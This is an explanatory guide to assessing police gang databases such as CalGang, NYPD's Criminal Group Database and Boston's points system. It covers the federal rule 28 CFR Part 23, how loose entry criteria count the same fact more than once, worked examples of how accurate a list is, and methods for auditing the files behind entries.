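# Gang and criminal-intelligence databases: how to assess a police list for error and abuse

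## What these lists are and why police keep them

A gang database is a police record of people whom officers believe to be gang members or their associates. Officers can usually add a name without a conviction, and often the person never learns of it. CalGang, which police agencies across California share, listed more than 150,000 people in November 2015. *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (California State Auditor, 2016) describes a man whom the Sonoma County Sheriff's Office had entered because he had supposedly admitted to gang membership when he was booked into jail and because his offense was consistent with gang activity. According to the supporting file, however, he had said in the booking interview that he was not in a gang and would rather live among the general jail population, and his offense was resisting arrest, which had no apparent link to gangs. The sheriff's office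 disagreed with the audit's findings and said that it had met or exceeded the guidelines for such systems.

That entry gave the man a gang label, which is a statement in a police record that a named person is a gang member or associate. CalGang is a criminal-intelligence database, a store of information about people whom police suspect of involvement in crime, separate from arrest and conviction records. Entry criteria are the written conditions that allow an officer to add someone to such a list.

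A criminal record, by contrast, lists arrests, charges, verdicts and sentences, all of them dated and officially documented. The Office of Justice Programs, the US Justice Department's grant-making arm, drew this contrast in its *1993 Revision and Commentary* (1993), describing criminal intelligence as "both factual and conjectural" and "current and subjective". A person with no criminal record can therefore have an intelligence record. In Texas, an agency may create one for someone who has never been arrested, according to the Texas State Auditor's Office's *Follow-up Audit on the Department of Public Safety's Texas Gang Intelligence Database* (2025).

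CalGang is what police call a pointer system, meaning that its records refer officers to documents held elsewhere, such as arrest reports, notes of street encounters and booking photographs. An entry is not meant to serve as evidence in court, and an officer who wants a warrant has to rely on the underlying documents. CalGang policy also barred officers from using an entry as the basis for expert opinion or for a statement of fact in an official report. Police officials told the California auditor that, because of these limits, being listed has little effect on a person. The auditor was not persuaded because it had found users who ignored the prohibitions.

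### What police want from a list

Much of the value of these databases comes from linking investigations. Suppose a witness to a robbery gives a detective a nickname and describes a tattoo. CalGang stores nicknames and tattoos along with vehicles, addresses and associates, so a search may produce a name and show that an agency two counties away has the field reports. Agencies told the California State Auditor that they valued CalGang for finding out about a suspect's dealings with police elsewhere in the state and for working with other agencies on gang cases. The Texas database, TxGANG, exists for the same sort of information exchange.

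Police also want to anticipate retaliation after a shooting. If the victim's crew is feuding with another, the victim's friends are possible attackers and members of the rival crew are possible targets. An officer who knows who belongs to which group can watch, warn or protect particular people in the days when revenge is most likely. New York's police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, told the city council in May 2025 that the department's database was a critical tool for understanding violence between crews and identifying likely targets of retaliation, according to citymeetings.nyc's summary of the testimony, *Defense of NYPD's criminal group database* (2025). She also warned that abolishing it would make the city less safe.

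London's Metropolitan Police also meant its list, the Gangs Violence Matrix, to protect people. Officers used it to rank gang members by the risk of harm they posed and to find repeat victims of violence who might accept help to leave a gang.

All of these uses depend on the label being right. If it is wrong, a detective follows a useless lead, or officers guard the wrong place after a shooting. Accuracy therefore matters as much for policing as for civil liberties. The California auditor wrote that bad data made CalGang less effective against crime and might also violate the privacy of the people in it.

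### The main US rule: 28 CFR Part 23

The principal federal standard for these databases is Part 23 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which grew out of problems with earlier police files. From the 1920s, police intelligence units kept dossiers of raw information on bootleggers and other suspected criminals. According to *A Brief History of Law Enforcement Intelligence*, a chapter in David Carter's guide for American police agencies, police later kept such files on suspected Communists and then, in the 1960s, on civil-rights and anti-war activists, typically with no specific crime in view. People in the files sued. Courts repeatedly ordered departments to purge the files, and many departments had to pay damages. The ACLU's *Comments on proposed amendments to 28 Code of Federal Regulations Part 23* (2008) describes the rule as one of the 1970s reforms that responded to these abuses,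 particularly those by local "red squads" that gathered files on activists and disrupted their work.

The immediate reason for federal rules on criminal intelligence systems was federal funding. The Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, a grant agency, was paying for networks through which police in several states pooled intelligence, but it had no comprehensive policy for them. Its head ordered a study in August 1977, according to *The Multi-State Regional Intelligence Projects* (1980), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. The study weighed the networks' usefulness against the danger to privacy. It also raised the constitutional concern that regional systems, once connected, might amount to a national intelligence system that Congress had never authorized and no state legislature could supervise. A review board adopted operating standards in June 1978, and the government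 reissued them in September 1980. The Office of Justice Programs revised the rule in September 1993. CustomsMobile's online copy of the regulations, *Part 23—Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies*, still listed the 1993 text as its source in June 2026.

The rule covers a database only if money from the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968 helps to run it. A grant for software or staff salaries is enough for as long as the support lasts. The rule also covers only information that agencies share. It does not cover a list that one department keeps for its own officers, unless the department lets other agencies query it, "as a matter of either policy or practice" in the words of the Office of Justice Programs. The Brennan Center's *National Security and Local Police* criticizes the funding condition because it leaves out newer information-sharing networks that rely on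 other federal grants.

Tips, case files and the field cards on which officers note street encounters are also exempt from the rule, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* from the National Criminal Intelligence Resource Center (NCIRC), which offers police training on the rule. The same gang label can therefore be subject to the federal limits in a shared database but not on a field card. Some agencies follow the rule by choice. The bodies that ran CalGang, for example, adopted it although it did not directly apply to them.

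Where the rule does apply, police may enter a person only on reasonable suspicion. NCIRC's *28 CFR Part 23 Regulation* defines this as enough facts to give a trained officer a basis to believe there is a "reasonable possibility" that the person is involved in a definable criminal activity or enterprise. A hunch is not enough, but the threshold is lower than probable cause, the standard for an arrest. Agencies may not record political, religious or social views or associations unless they relate directly to suspected crime. During the 1993 revision, one commenter thought these limits unnecessary and proposed admitting anything relevant to an agency's lawful purposes. The Office of Justice Programs replied that relevance was enough for a department's internal files but not for shared intelligence, because it could travel across the country and its subjects could not see it to correct it. The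 office added that a stricter test would save police from wasting time on vague information.

Official guidance relaxes the test for gangs. A gang can qualify as a criminal organization if state law defines it as one or if it is at least significantly involved in a definable crime. NCIRC advises that once the gang is in the database, an agency may enter anyone it identifies as a member "without individualized reasonable suspicion", so the officer doesn't have to suspect that person of a crime. The entry then depends on whether the group is a criminal gang and whether the person is a member, and the California auditor found weak support for both judgments. If the gang's record lapses, the agency must also remove each member unless it can show suspicion against that person. The ACLU criticized this kind of reasoning in 2008, when the Justice Department proposed to write organizations more explicitly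 into the rule, and warned of blacklists that would brand people as suspects for their associations rather than their conduct.

The limits on sharing are stricter on paper. An agency may pass intelligence only to someone with a need and a right to know it for law-enforcement work, and the recipient must agree to handle it under similar rules. The agency must record who received the information, when and why. As an exception, it may give an assessment of the intelligence to any official or private person when necessary to avoid imminent danger to life or property.

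Finally, no record may be kept for more than five years without a review. An agency must delete a record by its purge date unless it reviews the record and decides to keep the person on the list. This decision, called renewal, resets the deadline. The reviewer must record a name, a date and a reason. According to NCIRC, a new address is not a sufficient reason, because the agency must still reasonably suspect the person of current criminal activity. However, the Office of Justice Programs offered "subject believed still active in jurisdiction" as an acceptable explanation, which a reviewer could write about almost anyone without opening the file. The rule does not require agencies to tell people that they are listed. The government gave people's inability to check their records as a reason for the other safeguards, but did not give them a way to check.

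### The main lists

Some of the best-known "gang databases" consist of several record systems. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Chicago Police Department's "Gang Database"* (2019) found no unified list in that city, only gang information spread across many internal databases, forms and mapping tools. New York's police have a dedicated list but also hold gang labels in other systems, according to *An Investigation into NYPD's Criminal Group Database* (2023) by OIG-NYPD, the city's inspector general for the police. Anyone assessing a list has to establish first where the labels are held, because closing one database may leave the same label in another.

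| List | Keeper | Size | Dates | Latest reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalGang, California | Local police agencies, with state funding | More than 150,000 people (November 2015) | Software dates from 1997 | In use in August 2016 | California State Auditor |
| Chicago gang records | Chicago Police Department | No single list | Review in April 2019 | Spread across many systems in 2019 | Chicago Office of Inspector General |
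| Criminal Group Database, New York | New York City Police Department (NYPD) | 16,141 people (December 2022) | From 2013 | In use in 2026 | OIG-NYPD |
| TxGANG, Texas | Texas Department of Public Safety | 65,832 records (November 2024) | Audits in 2022 and 2025 | In use in January 2025 | Texas State Auditor's Office |
| Boston gang database | Boston Police Department | — | — | — | — |
| Gangs Violence Matrix, London | Metropolitan Police | Varied daily | 2012 to February 2024 | Discontinued | Metropolitan Police |

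The sizes are not strictly comparable. CalGang's figure includes "affiliates", people whom police suspect of crimes and know to associate with gang members. When New York police remove someone from their list, the name no longer appears in searches but stays in the underlying database.

New York's list remains in dispute. The NYPD revised its published policy, *Criminal Group Database* (2026), on February 4, 2026, and still described the database as a source of information for investigators. In April, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the results of recent reforms were part of an "active discussion". Campaigners who want the database abolished feared he was softening his position, according to Amsterdam News' *Calls grow for Mamdani to abolish the NYPD gang database* (2026).

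### Four different faults

Critics and defenders of these lists often misunderstand each other because "error" can mean several things. An unsupported entry lacks the evidence in police files that the criteria require. The Sonoma entry is a clear example, though the man may still have been a gang member, since people have reasons to deny membership to a jail officer. A false listing is an entry for someone who is not a member or associate, though the paperwork may be flawless. A teenager who wears the local colors and spends time with cousins in a gang could meet two criteria on many lists without ever joining. A stale entry was once true but no longer is.

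These faults need different checks. An auditor can find unsupported entries by reading the files, but will seldom find false listings that way, because the missing facts are usually held by the listed person or people who know them. The share of unsupported entries also doesn't give the list's positive predictive value, which is the share of listed people who are what the list says they are. In an invented list of 100 gang members, 20 entries are unsupported, but 15 of those 20 people are members. Of the 80 people whose entries are supported, 10 are not members. The list's positive predictive value is therefore 85%, but an audit of the files would find 80 sound entries and miss 10 of the 15 false listings.

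Deliberate misuse means knowingly making an entry without grounds or using the list for a purpose the rules forbid. Examples include the red squads' political files and an officer looking up a neighbor. NCIRC counts such lookups among common mistakes when the motive is curiosity. A bad entry alone does not prove misuse. Either a clerical slip or an invented admission could explain the gap between the Sonoma record and the booking interview. To tell which, an investigator would need to know who typed the entry and what that person had read.

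An assessor first examines the entry criteria and checks a sample of entries against the files. The assessor then compares the list's racial make-up with a benchmark (a chosen reference population) and traces who sees the label and what they do with it. The next checks cover notification (telling the person, or a child's parent, about the listing and its grounds), the chance to object, review dates and deletion. Finally, the assessor considers whether the list reduces crime and whether to repair, replace or close it. The same steps apply to an automated risk list, for which police apply a formula or trained model to their data to select or rank people.

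## Checking the rules for entry

Lengthy entry criteria can still be easy to meet, because an officer needs to satisfy only one of the accepted combinations of evidence. An assessor should write out each combination, then work out the least an officer could have seen in each case. The combination that is easiest to meet sets the real standard for entry. Vague words can also lower the standard. New York's criteria referred to "frequent" presence at a gang location, but OIG-NYPD noted in 2023 that the police had not defined the word.

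### New York's Option A and Option B

Until 2023, New York police could add a person to their gang database under either of two sets of criteria. Under Option A, either of two grounds was enough. The first was that the person had admitted membership to a police officer or on their own social-media account. The second was a reasonable belief, formed during an investigation, that the person belonged to a criminal group, together with identification by two independent and reliable sources. Those sources could be police officers, school safety agents, jail staff or outside agencies.

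Option B called for any two of these signs:

- frequent presence at a known gang location
- possession of gang-related documents
- association with known gang members
- social-media posts with known members while holding gang paraphernalia
- scars or tattoos associated with a gang
- frequent wearing of a gang's colors and frequent use of its hand signs
- "other"

The last item appears in the 2021 criteria as set out in *Plaintiffs 1-3 v. City of New York* (Cogan, 2025), a federal judge's ruling in a proposed class action against the database. The activation form, on which officers recorded their reasons, also had a box for it.

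For social media, Option A was the looser route, although it looks stricter because it seems to call for a confession or two witnesses. The department's policy described an online admission as a post in which the person "clearly articulated" membership, but it also accepted language, symbols, pictures or colors linked to a group. OIG-NYPD found approved entries in which officers had treated certain emojis, or a photograph of the person with known gang members, as an admission.

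Suppose an officer sees a teenager make a gang hand sign on the street. That is only one indicator under Option B, and it might not count because the rule required frequent use. If the teenager posts a photograph of the same gesture, an officer could add him to the database immediately under Option A. The officer might not need Option A, because, as OIG-NYPD pointed out, one picture could count under Option B as both a hand sign and a social-media post.

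Calling an emoji in a post an admission of gang membership hides the fact that an officer had to interpret it. A spoken confession carries weight because people seldom state a damaging fact about themselves unless it is true, but a teenager may have copied an emoji from a friend or a song. The plaintiffs in the class action allege that even a post reading "Happy birthday gang" was enough to count as an admission.

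Self-admission was also the most common ground in the database. Officers had cited it 10,326 times across the 16,141 entries active in December 2022. The criteria did not require them to record whether the person had spoken to an officer or posted something online, so the total mixes strong evidence with weak. Option B was the only basis for 1,933 entries (12%), and the other 88% rested at least partly on Option A.

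Option B's two-sign minimum offered less protection than it appears to. OIG-NYPD found that police had listed two minors partly for frequenting known gang locations, which were the public housing projects where they lived. A police representative also told the inspectors that someone who wrote "Happy Birthday" on a gang member's Facebook page could count as a known associate. A boy who lived in a listed project and posted birthday wishes to a neighbor in a gang could therefore have met both criteria. Once he was listed, his friends would have been easier to list too, because they associated with a known gang member.

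Neither option set a minimum age. Police had added two children aged 11 and five aged 12, though none of them was still listed as active by December 2022. California law sets the minimum age for CalGang at 13.

### What New York changed in 2023

The department abolished Option B in 2023. According to Cogan's summary of the plaintiffs' complaint, it left Option A substantively unchanged and did not remove people already entered under Option B. The court has yet to test these allegations. If they are right, some of the 1,933 people listed on Option B alone may still be in the database under criteria the police have abandoned. An assessor therefore needs the date and grounds of each entry as well as the current rule, because tightening the rule does not correct existing entries.

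The NYPD's policy of February 2026 tightens the two-source ground. Neither source may be the officer who nominates the person, and the belief that the person is a member needs a substantive explanation. Every recommendation must come with a written narrative and supporting documents. Only certain intelligence, narcotics and gun-violence units may make one, and a supervisor and a separate analysis team must approve it.

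However, one post on a person's own account can still be enough. The criteria no longer mention symbols and colors, but they don't specify what a post must contain, so an officer could still read an emoji as an admission. They also don't define "independent". Two detectives who both learned of a man's supposed membership by searching the same police system would appear on the form as two sources, though neither has firsthand knowledge of him.

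### How California and Boston combined the signs

Police departments across the United States use much the same criteria for adding someone to a gang database. OIG-NYPD reviewed 37 departments and found that the 22 with published criteria relied mainly on clothing, hangouts, informants, self-admission and social ties. Departments differ more in how many criteria an officer needs and how the criteria combine.

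At the time of the California State Auditor's 2016 report, CalGang users generally needed two criteria to enter a person. The criteria included an admission of membership, an arrest with known gang members, an informant's word, gang clothing, tattoos, hand signs, time spent in gang areas and contact with documented members. One criterion was enough if the person admitted membership in a jail classification interview, which staff use to decide where to house an inmate. A person could therefore qualify through a single remark in jail, or by spending one afternoon in a gang area with documented members. An admission in a jail interview may be unreliable, because a frightened inmate may claim membership in one gang to be housed away from its rival. The supposed admission in the Sonoma entry also came from a jail booking.

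Boston instead used a points system. Under the police department's 2017 rule, six points made someone a gang associate and ten made them a gang member. A gang tattoo was worth eight points. Each contact with a known member or associate was worth two, and "contact" included visiting or writing to one. Someone could therefore be listed as an associate after three meetings and as a member after five, without any sign of a crime. An officer could also list someone as a member without observing them at all, because a label from another police agency was worth nine points and an open category for information not covered elsewhere was worth one.

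The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit examined this system in the asylum case of Cristian Diaz Ortiz, a Salvadoran who had entered the United States at 16 and gone to live with relatives in East Boston. He said that the gang MS-13 had beaten and threatened him in El Salvador because he was an evangelical Christian. An immigration judge disbelieved him, largely because federal agents had produced a file from Boston's database that listed him as a verified MS-13 member.

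Diaz Ortiz had 21 points, all for being near other people. Eight contacts accounted for 16 of the points. They included smoking marijuana with another teenager, standing outside a building where one of his companions lived, and sitting in a stadium after hours. The other five points came from a school police report. Officers had chatted with a student in a full face mask, whom they identified as an MS-13 member, and then watched him walk over to a group of boys that included Diaz Ortiz. Police also once found a bicycle chain and padlock in Diaz Ortiz's backpack. He said they were for his bike, but a federal agent noted that MS-13 members commonly carried such chains as weapons.

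In *Diaz Ortiz v. Garland*, Lipez (2022), writing for the majority, found the label unreliable. Nobody had explained how the police chose the point values or why ten points should indicate membership. Officers had also applied the system erratically. They gave Diaz Ortiz five points for the school sighting, although it differed little from encounters that earned two, and no points for another sighting with supposed gang members. They gave him two points for his first recorded encounter even though the police report did not describe his companion as a gang member.

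The court's most important criticism for other lists was that the evidence could be circular. Several of his companions counted as gang members because they were listed as "verified" in the same database, possibly on the basis of their own contacts. If police list two friends because they spend time with each other, every meeting will add to both files, but neither file will contain independent evidence of gang membership.

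Lipez also concluded that the encounter reports should never have been in the database, because associating with possible criminals does not meet the federal rule's reasonable suspicion test. NCIRC's guidance on gang members is more lenient, but the agency would still first have to show that the person was a member, and the contacts did not show that.

The court held that the evidence could not support the immigration judge's finding and returned the case for a new hearing. It did not rule Boston's database unlawful, and it left the constitutional claim undecided. Two judges disagreed. Judge Lynch wrote in dissent that the immigration judge had relied mainly on inconsistencies in Diaz Ortiz's own testimony and on encounters he did not dispute, and that neither that judge nor the appeals board had mentioned the points. The last objection is true, but it does not make the label reliable, because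 the appeals board quoted the description of him as a "verified and active" member, which came from the points.

Boston had already revised its rule in June 2021. Reports of street encounters can no longer be the only basis for a listing. The revision also removed the open category and the lower "associate" threshold, leaving a single threshold of ten points. Another agency's label counts only if that agency's process is at least as rigorous as Boston's.

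### The Alien Enemy Validation Guide

In March 2025 the US government adopted a points form for deciding whether a Venezuelan citizen belonged to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Under the Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025), officers used the form for people aged 14 or over who were neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. Anyone they validated as a member faced detention and removal, with no right to a hearing.

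A score of eight or more validated the person. At six or seven, officers could validate the person after consulting a supervisor and lawyers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and reviewing all the facts. At five or fewer, they were not to validate the person at that time. A low score did not clear anyone, however, and new information could reopen the question. At least one scoring category had to involve conduct, or information received, within the past five years. Every validation also needed a supervisor's signature.

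The form grouped tattoos, clothing, hand signs, graffiti and social-media posts as "symbolism", and shared homes, group photographs and frequent company as "association". If all of a person's points came from these two groups, the weakest evidence on the form, the officer also had to consult a supervisor and ICE's lawyers, even if the points totalled eight or more.

| Evidence | Score | What the officer does |
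|---|---|---|
| Gang tattoo (4); gang insignia or dress (4) | 8 | Consults a supervisor and ICE's lawyers before deciding |
| Gang tattoo (4); law-enforcement report naming the person as a member (4) | 8 | Validates, subject to the usual supervisor's signature |
| Lives with known members (2); often seen closely associating with known leaders and members (2); appears in group photographs with them (2) | 6 | May validate after the same consultation |
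| Court record naming the person as a member and describing specific gang activity (5) | 5 | Does not validate at that time |

The first two cases have the same score and the same tattoo, but in the second, an earlier police report replaces the clothing. The form counted such reports as "criminal conduct and information", so the extra consultation no longer applied. An earlier gang label could therefore supply half the points and also remove the safeguard.

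The scoring instructions did not require the officer to find out what the earlier label was based on. If a previous officer had identified the man as a gang member because of his tattoo, the same tattoo would now account for all eight points, four directly and four through the report. The form expressly allowed validations by the federal prison service and information from reliable foreign partners. Its wording was also broad enough to cover a local police label like the one Boston gave Diaz Ortiz. The five-year limit might not exclude an old label either, since the information might only need to have arrived recently.

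The weights are difficult to defend. A tattoo and a piece of clothing outscored a court record that named the person and described his conduct. Credible statements from victims, community members or informants earned three points, one fewer than a tattoo. Officials did not explain in the guidance how they had arrived at these values. The First Circuit had found the same gap in Boston's system three years earlier.

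Supervisors could correct some of these results by considering all relevant facts, asking for more information and requiring an interview before signing. But the form's default at eight points was to proceed, and a supervisor who saw a tattoo and a law-enforcement report listed would have had no obvious reason to suspect that they were the same piece of evidence.

### Counting one fact several times

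A second sign makes the first more convincing only if it adds information. Points systems and two-sign rules are both based on the assumption that it does. Someone who lives in a housing project will naturally spend time there and know other residents. If police regard the project as a gang location and some of its residents as gang members, living there is enough to give him two signs.

In a hypothetical housing project, 100 of the 1,000 young men belong to a gang. Police regularly see 90 of the members in the courtyard, but also 450 of the 900 non-members. A young man regularly seen there therefore has a 17% chance of being a member (90 out of 540). The police then add a second criterion, contact with known members, which also fits 90% of members and half of non-members.

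If the two signs were unrelated within each group, 81 members and 225 non-members would show both. The chance that a man with both signs is a member would rise to 26%, so about three out of four people on the list would still not be gang members. But if everybody in the courtyard mixes with everybody else, the same 540 men show both signs. A two-sign rule would then list all 540, and its positive predictive value would be 17%, the same as that of a one-sign rule.

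Data from New York suggest that this problem occurs in practice. OIG-NYPD calculated how often officers cited each pair of criteria together, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always go together. Gang locations and known members scored 0.78, and colors and hand signs scored 0.64. Option B explains part of this, since an officer with one sign had to find another. It does not explain why officers paired those particular signs, because locations and tattoos scored only 0.05. The figures describe what officers wrote on forms, so they cannot show how often the two signs came from a single observation, but they do show which pairs an assessor should examine.

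Sometimes the form shows that officers counted the same evidence twice. Officers added one New Yorker to the database for "social media" and "other", then explained "other" as social media. Under the validation guide, one group photograph posted online could earn two points as a group photograph and two more as a post showing activity with known members. Moving in with a cousin who belonged to the gang could bring two points each for the shared home, being seen together and family pictures, if other members were around.

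An agency can reduce this problem and keep its point system by grouping related signs and counting only the strongest sign in each group. A person's address, associates and photographs would then together earn no more points than the strongest of them alone. The agency would still need to show that the remaining points distinguish gang members from their neighbors.

### The case for flexible criteria

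Police have reasons for wanting entry rules that leave room for interpretation. Dermot Shea, then New York's chief of detectives, told the city council in 2018 that gangs with rigid hierarchies had broken up into many smaller crews. The symbols and alliances of such crews can change faster than a department rewrites its policy. Members may also avoid obvious signs. A newspaper article in the Diaz Ortiz case reported that one MS-13 leader had told members to dress down and carry a bicycle chain with a lock instead of a gun or knife. Officers who could count only a fixed set of colors and emblems would miss people who followed that advice.

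Appearance becomes less useful as evidence of gang membership when members try to hide their affiliation. If members stop wearing a gang's colors, a larger share of the people still wearing them will be outsiders. If members start carrying bicycle locks, the new sign will also fit the neighborhood's cyclists. A lock may give an officer good reason to ask questions or keep watching, but it is weak evidence of membership without other information.

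New York's use of its "other" category also gives the argument little support. Police officials told OIG-NYPD that experience with investigative databases had shown the need for a catchall. In the inspectors' sample, officers had used it for Facebook photographs, emojis, informants' intelligence, language and social media, all of which the named criteria already covered. The category had made the second sign easier to find without adding new kinds of evidence.

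The department has since abandoned Option B and continues to run the database. That suggests it can do without many loose signs of membership, although it doesn't show how many gang members the narrower rule misses. One drawback of a rule based on conduct is that it would keep a new recruit off the list if he had not yet done anything for the gang, even though he may be in danger from its rivals. Officers could still record what they had seen in a field note or case file, but they would lose the convenience of a gang label that appears whenever a colleague searches his name. A mistaken label does so much damage because it appears in those searches too.

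### What a defensible rule would require

A defensible rule starts by requiring the officer to describe something the person did for the gang or with it, such as taking part in a robbery or hiding a weapon, and to say when it happened. Four of the departments that OIG-NYPD reviewed, in Albuquerque, Denver, Evanston and Minneapolis, required past or current criminal behavior. But this could include gang membership itself. Where it does, the requirement may add nothing, because the officer can still use the person's clothes and companions as proof of membership.

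The rule should also require independent sources, meaning people or records with separate knowledge of the facts. Two officers who have read the same report count as one source. An earlier gang label should not count as evidence by itself. The officer should check the file behind the label and use the evidence there, unless the new entry already uses it.

A reviewer can check all this if the officer writes down the grounds for entry. For a social-media post, the officer should attach the post, give its date and explain why it is a claim of membership rather than a joke or a greeting. OIG-NYPD recommended written guidance with examples of how much evidence is enough. Such guidance would also make it harder for two officers to reach opposite results on the same facts.

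The rule should have no "other" category. When a crew adopts a new symbol, the department can add it to a dated guide, with evidence that members use it and a note on who else does. Officers then have an up-to-date list of signs, and a reviewer can see which signs were valid on the day an entry was made.

Under these requirements, the man with a tattoo and an earlier police label would not meet any threshold automatically. An officer would first have to read the earlier report. If it described him collecting money for the gang, that conduct could support an entry once a second source confirmed it. If it described only the tattoo, the officer would have just one sign, which would not be grounds to list him.

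## Testing entries against the evidence

An entry can satisfy every written rule and still name someone who has never been in a gang. An auditor can check whether the evidence is in the files, but has to look beyond police files to learn how many listed people are really members.

### Why most names on a list can be wrong

Gang members are a small minority in most populations, so if police wrongly list even a small percentage of non-members, the list can contain more wrong names than right ones.

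In a hypothetical city with 100,000 young men, 2% belong to gangs. Using their criteria, the police list 60% of the 2,000 members and wrongly list 2% of the 98,000 other men. The list then holds 1,200 members and 1,960 non-members, so only 38% of its 3,160 names are right, even though a member is 30 times as likely as a non-member to be on it.

If the police also required corroboration, such as a second source with separate knowledge of the facts, the wrongful rate would fall to 0.2% and the share of members caught to 50%.

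| Invented city of 100,000 young men | Original criteria | With corroboration |
|---|---|---|
| Members listed | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Non-members listed | 1,960 | 196 |
| Total listed | 3,160 | 1,196 |
| Positive predictive value | 38% | 84% |
| Members missed | 800 | 1,000 |

Requiring corroboration removes 200 gang members from the list, along with 1,764 men who were wrongly labelled as members. A commander may regret losing the 200, but an officer who assumed that a man on the original list was a member would have been wrong more often than right.

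Police could object that they don't screen whole cities. Officers nominate people they meet during investigations or see with known groups, and gang members are more common among these people. Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 such men are members. The original criteria would then list 600 members and only 80 others, so 88% of the people listed would be members.

That objection has force, but it assumes that the criteria still catch only 2% of non-members. The cousins, neighbors and classmates of gang members show many of the same signs as the members. If the criteria catch 20% of them, the list will have 800 wrong names and 600 right ones, and its positive predictive value will fall to 43%. The most important figure is how often the criteria catch non-members from the same streets, and police files contain little information about that.

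### Comparing lists with offending and self-reports

Researchers have used records of offending and people's own accounts of gang membership as outside evidence. In *The Validity of Police Gang Intelligence Lists* (2000), Charles Katz, Vincent Webb and David Schaefer compared the arrest records of young people whom police in Mesa, Arizona, had documented as gang members with those of delinquent youths who had not been documented. The documented group had more serious arrest records, which counts against the view that police pick names more or less at random from the teenagers they stop.

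A list can look valid in a comparison of arrest records even if most of the names on it are wrong. In the invented city, 62% of the men on the original list were not gang members. Suppose that gang members average three arrests each and other young men average half an arrest. The men on the list would then average 1.4 arrests, nearly three times as many as the men left off it.

Arrests are an imperfect measure because officers may watch listed people more closely and so arrest them more often, and because an arrest may have been one of the grounds for the listing. A researcher can reduce these problems by using offenses from before the entry date and leaving out any arrest that the entry cites.

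G. David Curry's *Self-Reported Gang Involvement and Officially Recorded Delinquency* (2000) linked survey answers from pupils at Chicago middle schools to their later police records. Pupils who had reported gang involvement were more likely to appear in those records as offenders, so the two sources overlapped to some extent. A study that starts with self-declared members shows how many of them come to police attention, but to estimate a list's positive predictive value, a researcher has to start with the people on the list.

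The question is harder to frame for London's Gangs Violence Matrix, which combined a claim about gang membership with a score for the risk of violence. James Densley and David Pyrooz considered the list alongside American research on gang databases in *The Matrix in Context* (2020). A low score weakens the case for keeping someone on a list meant for violent offenders, whether or not the gang label is true. It doesn't prove the label false, since a person may belong to a gang and do nothing violent.

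A direct test would compare a random sample of listed people with unlisted people from the same streets. Interviewers with no ties to the police would ask both groups about gang membership, promise confidentiality and keep the answers from the police. Some members would deny belonging and some non-members would claim to belong, so the researchers would also need accounts from people who know the neighborhood, such as youth workers. The result would still be an estimate of the rate of false listings.

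### How to audit the files

Auditing the files is cheaper, and a police department has fewer excuses for failing such an audit. The auditor starts with a complete export of the list and draws entries at random, so that nobody can skew the sample toward well-kept files. If some groups are especially important, such as children or people listed by a particular unit, the auditor draws a separate random sample from each.

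The precision of the estimate depends much more on the size of the sample than on the size of the list. If about 13% of entries lack support, a random sample of roughly 175 will usually give an estimate within five percentage points of the true figure. A margin of three points requires about 480 entries. An auditor who wants equally precise figures for four agencies needs a sample of that size from each.

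For each ground in an entry, the auditor then looks for the original document, such as a field note, an arrest report or a saved post, and checks that it predates the entry. The document may support the ground, fail to mention it or contradict it. Auditors should count contradictions separately, because a missing note may be a filing problem, but a note that records a denial of membership suggests something went wrong when the officer or clerk made the entry.

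The auditor also has to decide how far to trust an officer's judgment. If a report describes a tattoo as a gang tattoo, the auditor can accept the description or ask for evidence that the gang uses that tattoo. The second approach will find more faults, so readers can learn little from a published error rate unless they know which approach the auditor used.

Finally, the auditor should give the agency the record numbers of the failed entries and a chance to find the missing documents, then publish the failure rates from before and after the agency's search. If the agency needs weeks to find evidence for an entry, officers who had already relied on that entry probably did so without seeing the evidence.

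Auditors must be independent of the people who enter the records. A sergeant in Sonoma County told the California State Auditor that he entered about 95% of his agency's CalGang records. He was also responsible for auditing the whole region's records. CalGang's own audits covered 30 records a year in each region, or 330 statewide, out of more than 150,000. Officials reported the results aloud at meetings, and the minutes did not show in enough detail how they had dealt with the problems.

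### What California's auditor found

In a 2016 review, the state auditor examined the Los Angeles and Santa Ana police departments and the sheriff's offices of Santa Clara and Sonoma counties. The auditor chose these agencies based on location, the number of gang members and users, and whether they had answered a survey. The auditor selected 25 people listed by each agency and traced 563 separate grounds for their listing back to the source documents.

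Of those 563 grounds, 131 (23%) lacked adequate support. The auditor concluded that for 13 of the 100 people, too little remained to justify the listing. The share of people is lower because the average file contained between five and six grounds, so a person could lose one or two and still qualify.

| Agency | People without adequate support | Grounds without adequate support |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 2 of 25 | 48 of 213 (23%) |
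| Santa Ana | 3 of 25 | 15 of 104 (14%) |
| Santa Clara | 1 of 25 | 20 of 127 (16%) |
| Sonoma | 7 of 25 | 48 of 119 (40%) |

Several agencies could add to one person's record, so some of the faults in an agency's sample came from other agencies. The San Jose police had made most of the unsupported entries in the Santa Clara sample, and other agencies in Sonoma's region had made nearly half of those in the Sonoma sample.

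The auditor mostly deferred to the police. If an officer had written that a tattoo, a style of dress or a place was gang-related, the auditor accepted it. For gang areas, the auditor accepted the word of CalGang administrators even when the officer had written nothing. The failures are therefore mainly cases in which the source document did not contain the information in the database entry.

| Ground for listing | Checked | Without adequate support |
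|---|---|---|
| Admitted membership | 136 | 31 (23%) |
| Gang tattoos | 104 | 16 (15%) |
| Seen with documented members | 98 | 28 (29%) |
| Arrested for an offense consistent with gang activity | 70 | 29 (41%) |
| Seen in gang areas | 63 | 6 (10%) |
| Admission in a jail classification interview | 35 | 3 (9%) |
| Gang dress | 33 | 7 (21%) |
| Gang symbols or hand signs | 12 | 3 (25%) |
| Named by a reliable informant or source | 11 | 8 (73%) |
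| Named by an untested informant | 1 | 0 |

The unsupported admissions are the most troubling because a confession sounds like the best evidence available. In those cases, the documents either contained no admission or recorded that the person had denied being a current member. In one Sonoma file, a man had told jail staff that he was not currently in the gang and had asked not to be housed with it. The only ground with any support was that he had been seen with documented members, and that support consisted of an officer seeing him in the garage of a house that a documented member had left.

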